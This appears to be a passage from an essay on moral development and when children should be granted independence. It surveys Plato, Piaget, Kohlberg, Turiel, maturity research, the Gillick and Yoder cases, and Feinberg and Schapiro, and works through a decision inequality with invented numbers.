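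One result from the first study points the other way. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards they were less inclined than the meat groups to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realised how demanding it was. The result comes from a single answer on a questionnaire, and nobody checked what they spent.

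Professional ethicists have heard more moral arguments refuted than almost anyone. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that earlier research found ethicists behave no better than other professors on many measures, from giving to charity to keeping in touch with their mothers. On the whole they don't seem to behave much worse either, though Plato might have expected them to. One exception comes from Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), which found that obscure recent books on ethics were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books on other areas of philosophy, though we don't know who took them. In any case, most ethicists are over thirty and chose the subject, so they may resemble the steady people whom Plato would have let in.

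The closest parallel to Plato's adopted son comes from a study that was not about teaching. Kohlberg and Kramer (1969), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Childhood and Adult Moral Development*, followed a group of young men from school into adulthood. In the first years of college, about a fifth of the middle-class men began to talk as if morality were only a matter of opinion and people might as well do what they liked. By twenty-five, they had all returned to more conventional views. This supports Plato's view that the young are vulnerable, but not that the damage lasts. The sample was small, and the study recorded what the men said in interviews, so their behaviour may have been better than their talk.

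The classroom experiments cannot settle the matter, because they never put a student in the adopted son's position. Rachels's argument works only on someone who already believes it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, so the class relied on one part of the students' upbringing to criticise another. The adopted son has no such belief left to argue from. No researcher has tested a person whose whole moral outlook has been refuted, and no ethics committee would allow it. People who leave a strict religious sect may come closest to his position. Researchers could follow them for ten years to see how they live, but they differ from those who stay, and many have another way of life in view before they leave. How they live would also depend on whether they had anyone to talk to, as the doubting young man in the *Laws* has the Athenian.

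## At what age, and by whose decision, should independence be granted?

Other people eventually have to stop making a child's decisions for her, however well they have brought her up. In law, this usually happens on a birthday. Most countries treat people as adults at eighteen for most purposes, though in the United States many people can drive earlier and must wait until twenty-one to buy alcohol. Parents start handing over decisions much earlier and have no set date to go by. Psychologists can tell them a good deal about what people can do at various ages, but not how much ability is enough for independence or who should judge it.

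### From obedience to cooperation

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) thought that children have two moralities, one after the other. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) explains that the first rests on respect for authorities. A child of six thinks rules are sacred and that being fair means obeying them. The second rests on mutual respect among equals, and children who have reached it see rules as agreements they can change if everyone consents.

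Piaget told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse, because he had done more damage. Older children were more likely to judge the boys by their motives. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, puts the change at about age ten or eleven.

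Piaget thought children develop what he called autonomous morality mainly by dealing with one another. A father can end an argument about bedtime by giving an order, but two girls who both want to go first have to agree on a rule. Piaget therefore wanted schools to use democratic methods and teachers to talk with pupils as equals. A girl of eleven may be autonomous in his sense and still have no say over her own bedtime.

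Ray (2025), in *Parents and Peers*, argues that children cannot learn all this from other children. Parents first teach a child to control his impulses by following rules, and other children then teach him that he can help make the rules. This seems right, since a boy who has never learned to wait his turn will have few playmates. But if an adult settles every quarrel in the playground, the children never have to work out a rule for themselves.

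### Kohlberg's six stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg doubted that moral thinking stops developing at eleven. In the 1950s he began interviewing boys in Chicago about moral dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz steals a drug for his dying wife after the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the money. Kohlberg paid more attention to the boys' reasons than to whether they approved of the theft, and he sorted those reasons into six stages.

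| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical comment on Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authorities and avoiding punishment | He was wrong, because stealing gets you punished |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests, often by fair exchange | He was right if he needs his wife, who may return the favour |
| 3 | Being a good person, as those close to one would see it | He was right, because no good husband would let his wife die |
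| 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society in order | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone with a good motive broke the law |
| 5 | Respecting basic rights, and laws that people could freely agree to | He was right, because life matters more than property, but the judge should still punish him lightly |
| 6 | Following universal principles of justice | He was right, because even the druggist would agree if he did not know which of the three people he would be |

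People at the same stage can reach either verdict. A child at the first stage, for example, may say that Heinz can take the drug because it is only small and nobody will punish him.

Kohlberg claimed that people go through the stages in order, without skipping any. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), by Colby and colleagues, tested this on 58 boys who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start. The researchers interviewed them again every three or four years for twenty years. According to Crain, they used seven of the boys to work out a stricter scoring method and the other 51 to test the claim. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of going backwards. However, Kohlberg had changed the scoring after earlier studies found more skipping and regression, so the result may partly reflect the new method.

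The study found few people at the highest stages. Stage 4 did not become the most common stage until the boys were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, partly because he and others were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way. Crain reports that most middle-class adults in American cities reach stage 4 and that a small percentage do some reasoning at stage 5. In isolated villages in many countries, adults rarely reason beyond stage 3.

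Suppose a government let people make their own moral decisions only once they had reached stage 5 of Kohlberg's scale. Nobody in the study would have been free to do so before his mid-twenties, and most never would have been. Entire villages would have no one who qualified, so people from the city would have to supervise them. Anyone who makes a philosophical grasp of justice a condition of independence is committed to something like this rule, though Kohlberg did not propose it.

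A village grandmother who reasons at stage 3 can evidently run her own life. Most of her decisions concern people she knows, and Crain says stage 3 reasoning works best for such decisions. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, likewise think Kohlberg's theory suits questions about laws and institutions better than questions about how to treat friends. A teenager's first independent decisions are mostly about friends.

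The interviews may also underrate people. Rest and colleagues point out that the interviews count only reasons people can put into words, and people often understand more than they can explain. On the Defining Issues Test, where people only have to rank reasons, more of them recognise the advanced ones as important. So the top stages may be less rare than Kohlberg's figures suggest, though still too rare to be a general requirement.

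### What small children already know

The psychologist Elliot Turiel disagreed with Piaget and Kohlberg, who both thought that small children treat all rules as commands from authority. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as calling a teacher by her surname. A researcher can test whether a child sees the difference by asking whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it.

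Judith Smetana (1981) asked nursery-school children about rules in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules*. Children as young as about three tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong even without a rule against it, but that where to put toys depended on the school's decision. They also thought hitting was more serious than misplacing toys.

A three-year-old can already make simple moral judgements that don't depend on what adults permit. But knowing when to break a promise is much harder than knowing that hitting is wrong. Upbringing also affects where people draw the line between morality and convention. When researchers asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that are offensive but harm nobody, such as eating one's own dead dog, students at elite universities usually called them a matter of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in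 Brazil, said the acts were wrong everywhere.

Many nursery-age children already make some moral judgements of their own, and almost no one reaches Kohlberg's highest stages of moral development. Parents therefore need a standard of readiness for independence somewhere between the two, and it probably has to vary with the decision.

### Calm thinking and self-control

Even people who judge well may not do what they judge best. Carr (1996), in *Varieties of Incontinence*, reports that Kohlberg saw this problem early and wanted to build up people's "ego-strength", meaning qualities such as patience, perseverance and self-control. Carr rightly objects that these qualities can serve bad ends as well as good ones, since a burglar can also be patient. But a person with good judgement still needs them, and they may develop later than the judgement does.

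Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, looked for such a gap in cities in eleven countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They recruited 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 and reported age patterns for 5,227 of them.

One group of tests measured cognitive capacity. People repeated strings of digits backwards, held items in memory and produced as many words as they could in a minute. A second group of tests measured psychosocial maturity, or the ability to restrain oneself in exciting or risky situations. These tests covered resistance to pressure from friends, willingness to wait for a larger reward, learning to avoid the losing packs in a card game, and pausing before starting a puzzle.

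Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about sixteen and then changed little, except in Jordan. Psychosocial maturity kept rising after eighteen. An earlier study of more than 900 people had found much the same, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*. Icenogle and colleagues therefore suggest two legal ages. One, perhaps sixteen, would apply to decisions that people can make calmly, and the other, eighteen or later, to decisions in which excitement or pressure may overcome their judgement. A sixteen-year-old girl might then be able to consent to an operation after a long talk with her doctor but still be too young to buy whisky.

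The case for the later age is not clear-cut. In seven of the eleven countries, psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line up to the age of thirty, so no single age stood out. In the United States it levelled off in the twenties, in Colombia it fell after the mid-twenties, and in Jordan and Kenya it had no clear connection with age. The choice of eighteen seems to owe at least as much to existing law as to these results. The researchers also tested different people at each age, and none of the tests was about morality. Being good at repeating digits backwards does not show that a boy can judge whether to report a friend for stealing.

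Later work also raises the earlier age. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The seventeen tasks tested abilities including memory, planning, and holding back an automatic response. Performance improved quickly between ten and fifteen and more slowly until eighteen, and it reached adult levels between eighteen and twenty. That is two to four years later than sixteen, perhaps because some of the tasks require self-control as well as thought.

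*A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,093 young people from about age ten. On average, they improved on all three executive function tasks up to seventeen. By twenty-one, progress on two of the tasks seemed to be slowing, though the pandemic disrupted the last round of testing.

People of the same age differed widely. On a planning puzzle with a top score of four, the average rose from 1.9 at age ten to 2.4 at seventeen, but the standard deviation was about 0.7 at both ages. Many ten-year-olds must therefore have outscored many seventeen-year-olds, although some of the variation is probably due to luck on a short test.

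Brain scans do not give a more exact age. *Neurodevelopmental justice*, a 2026 paper on criminal responsibility in Puerto Rico, notes that individuals vary substantially and that differences in brain maturity do not translate directly into differences in behaviour.

### A birthday, a test or one decision at a time

Any fixed age will be wrong for many people, but a birthday is easy to check, everyone knows in advance when it will come, and nobody has to convince an official that they deserve independence. A girl also becomes an adult at the same age whether her father admires her opinions or dislikes them.

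Nobody has a test of moral judgement comparable to a driving test, which works reasonably well because examiners broadly agree about what good driving is and can watch a candidate do it. A general test of maturity sounds fairer than an age limit because it assesses the person, but Folker and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a poor guide even to much simpler abilities. At seventeen, the correlation between scores on any two of their three tasks was 0.2 or lower, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Planning scores at fourteen were also only weakly correlated with the same people's planning scores at seventeen (0.26).

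It would also be unfair to test the young but not adults. Locke required no more understanding of a son than of his father, and many fathers would fail a serious ethics exam. If everyone had to take the test, whoever set it could use it to exclude people. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting.

The remaining method is to ask whether this person can make this decision. English law adopted it for medical treatment in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Government guidance allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to give contraception to a girl under sixteen without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick asked her local health authority to promise not to do this for any of her five daughters, and sued when it refused. She lost, won on appeal, then lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, which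 was the country's highest court at the time.

Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter. For contraception, he set a fairly high standard, requiring a girl to understand the doctor's advice and the moral and family questions involved, including her relationship with her parents. Lord Fraser said that parents have rights over a child for the child's benefit, and he listed things a doctor should check, such as whether he could persuade the girl to tell her parents and whether she was likely to have sex anyway. Lord Templeman dissented, accepting that girls under sixteen need to practise many things, "but sex is not one of them".

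Under this approach, a boy of thirteen may be able to consent to a filling but not to heart surgery. That fits the evidence that abilities develop unevenly, but the approach takes time, and two doctors may disagree about the same boy. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal decided that a court could overrule a young person's refusal of treatment even if she was competent to agree to it. One case concerned a girl of sixteen with anorexia who did not want to move to a specialist unit. Refusing treatment is often more dangerous than accepting it, which is a decent reason for extra caution, but adults do not really respect a girl's judgement if they accept it only when she agrees with her doctors.

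A fixed age suits voting, where the state has to treat millions of people alike and one foolish vote does little harm. Judging each decision separately suits a doctor treating one patient, or parents who know their child well. A test is best kept for skills that an examiner can observe.

### Keeping a future open

Parents still have to decide how to handle choices a child cannot yet make. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed this in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Murdoch (2014) explains in *Re-defining an Open Future* that Feinberg thought children have some rights that adults must keep in trust for them. A six-year-old girl cannot choose a career, but adults can violate her right to choose one by closing off the options before she grows up. For the same reason, they may sometimes have to stop her from doing what she wants now.

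Feinberg's main test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, but some Amish parents took theirs out after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen, to protect their religious way of life. The United States Supreme Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Burger worried that two more years of school would let the state influence a child's religious future. Feinberg replied that the state should aim to let the child decide that future, and he thought Burger had paid little attention to the child's interest in choosing a vocation. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the courts should ask the children what they wanted.

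The political theorist William Galston finds Feinberg's proposal implausible because families cannot help shaping their children. Murdoch answers that Feinberg never denied this. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values, and thought a child contributes more to her own character as she grows. He objected only to influence that leaves her unable to choose differently as an adult.

This answers Galston, but it is harder to say how open a future has to be. A girl who waits until eighteen to decide whether to become a ballet dancer has waited too long, because she needed to start training years earlier. Her parents cannot keep every option open, so they should probably most protect the options that nearly any adult might need, such as being able to read, earn a living and leave.

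Tamar Schapiro takes a different, Kantian approach in *What Is a Child?* (1999). She thinks that acting for oneself requires settled principles for choosing between impulses, and that a child is still working out which principles are hers. When a father stops his four-year-old from giving away her coat in January, he is not overruling her considered view, because she does not yet have one. Schapiro compares the child to a society without a constitution, much as Plato did. Children leave this condition partly through play, by trying out characters before they have one of their own. They may govern themselves in some matters earlier than in others, and adults must help them rather than keep them dependent.

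Feinberg and Schapiro could disagree about an Amish girl of fourteen who, after thinking hard, wants to leave school to work on the farm. On Schapiro's account, adults have a strong reason to respect her wish if it rests on principles of her own. Feinberg's account gives them a reason to keep her in school, because at thirty she may want a job that requires more education. Feinberg seems to have the better case, since two more years of school will not prevent her from farming. If she only wanted to stop going to her parents' church for a while, Schapiro's view would be more convincing, because she could easily go back.

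### A constructed example

All of these cases depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An example with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine with a person's ability.

A girl of fourteen has learned from her parents always to tell an adult when a friend is in trouble. A friend has been missing maths lessons, and the girl wants to say nothing and talk to her instead. Let *p* be the chance that her own choice would turn out better than the rule. Let *G* be the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it does not, and *V* the value of the practice she gets by deciding. Her parents should let her decide when

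*pG* + *V* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *G* is 10, *L* is 20 and the value of practice, *V*, is 3. Then *pG* + *V* is 0.6 × 10 + 3 = 9, and (1 − *p*)*L* is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so she should decide. Without the value of practice, the first total would be only 6, and her parents should insist on the rule.

Now suppose the friend has stopped eating. The girl is as mature as she was in the case of the maths lessons, and everything else is the same except that the loss if she is wrong is 100. The right side becomes 0.4 × 100 = 40, far more than 9, so her parents should not leave the decision to her.

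Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest *p* at which she should be free to choose:

*p* > (*L* − *V*) / (*G* + *L*).

The threshold is 17/30, or about 0.57, for the missed lessons and 97/110, or about 0.88, for the friend who has stopped eating. If the harm from a mistake would be smaller than the benefit of the practice, the threshold falls below zero, and her parents should let her choose even if they are sure she is wrong. This is a good reason to let a small boy spend his pocket money on a toy that will soon break.

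Because there is a gap between calm thinking and self-control, *p* varies with the situation. The same girl might have a *p* of 0.7 at home in the evening and 0.5 in front of six friends who are begging her to keep quiet. With the threshold at 0.57, she should decide about the missed lessons at home, not in front of her friends. Her parents could ask her to sleep on it.

The inequality applies only when the girl would depart from the rule, since otherwise her freedom does no harm. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, and here the friend bears most of the loss while the girl gets the practice. It also leaves out what people are entitled to decide, so parents can use this reasoning with a child but should not expect to keep using it with an adult.

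### The assessor's problem

The answer also depends on who estimates the numbers. The girl's parents will probably estimate *p* from how often she has been right before, but they may judge whether she was right by whether they would have done the same. If she agrees with them, they think her mature and give her more freedom, which she uses as they would have, but if she disagrees, they conclude that she is not ready. Since *p* concerns only cases in which she departs from what they taught her, parents who reason like this will set it close to zero however old she gets.

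Plato's elders faced the same difficulty when they tested whether young guardians could be argued out of their beliefs, and so would the despots whom Mill allowed to rule peoples he considered immature. Psychologists face it too. Rest and colleagues remark that people sounded like the philosopher John Rawls in Kohlberg's reports of his interviews, and Kohlberg shared Rawls's idea of justice, while people sounded like feminists in the reports of Carol Gilligan, who called Kohlberg's theory sexist. Snarey and Samuelson say that research on non-Western groups has found genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's scoring manual does not cover. Someone who reasoned from one of these principles could have seemed less advanced than they were.

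Assessors can reduce the problem by listening to a person's reasons before they hear her conclusion. The parents might ask their daughter to make the best case for telling an adult about the missed lessons, and to say what would change her mind and what she will do if she is wrong. If she answers well and still disagrees with them, she has given better evidence of good judgement than a sister who agrees but cannot say why. This only partly works, because most people find reasons more convincing when they like the conclusion. As a cruder check, a father can ask himself when he last thought his daughter had decided something sensibly but differently from him. If he can't think of an occasion, he should doubt his own assessment before hers.

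### Trials, other assessors and appeals

Parents can rely less on their own opinion by letting the girl try. They might leave her to deal with the missed lessons for two weeks and then see what happened. A trial can also make a larger decision safe enough to leave to her. Suppose she agrees to tell the school nurse if her friend skips lunch again tomorrow. If that reduces the possible loss from 100 to 20, the calculation comes out in her favour again.

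The parents should settle the terms of the trial beforehand, or they may be tempted to end it at her first mistake, even though she is supposed to learn partly from mistakes. They should not read too much into one result, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Some decisions, such as having a baby, can't be tried out temporarily.

Several assessors are often better than one. If three people each judge correctly 70% of the time (again an invented figure) and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time. But if all three grew up in the same church and share a blind spot, asking all of them may be no better than asking one. The parents would do better to include someone brought up differently, such as a teacher or an aunt by marriage, even if they dislike that person's opinions.

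The girl also needs someone to appeal to if she thinks the decision is unfair. *Gillick* in effect gave some girls an appeal from their parents to a doctor. Under the Children Act 1989, a child in England can ask a court for permission to apply for an order about where she lives. The court may give permission only if it is satisfied that she understands enough to make the application, so she has to pass one assessment before she can challenge another. Most family disagreements should not go to court. A grandmother can hear an appeal about a curfew if the parents have agreed in advance to take her answer seriously.

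An appeal may go wrong for the same reason as the first decision, especially in a small community where everyone thinks alike. This is one reason to keep a fixed age of adulthood. Even if a girl's parents, teachers and grandmother all mistake her disagreement for immaturity, she will still gain her independence at eighteen.
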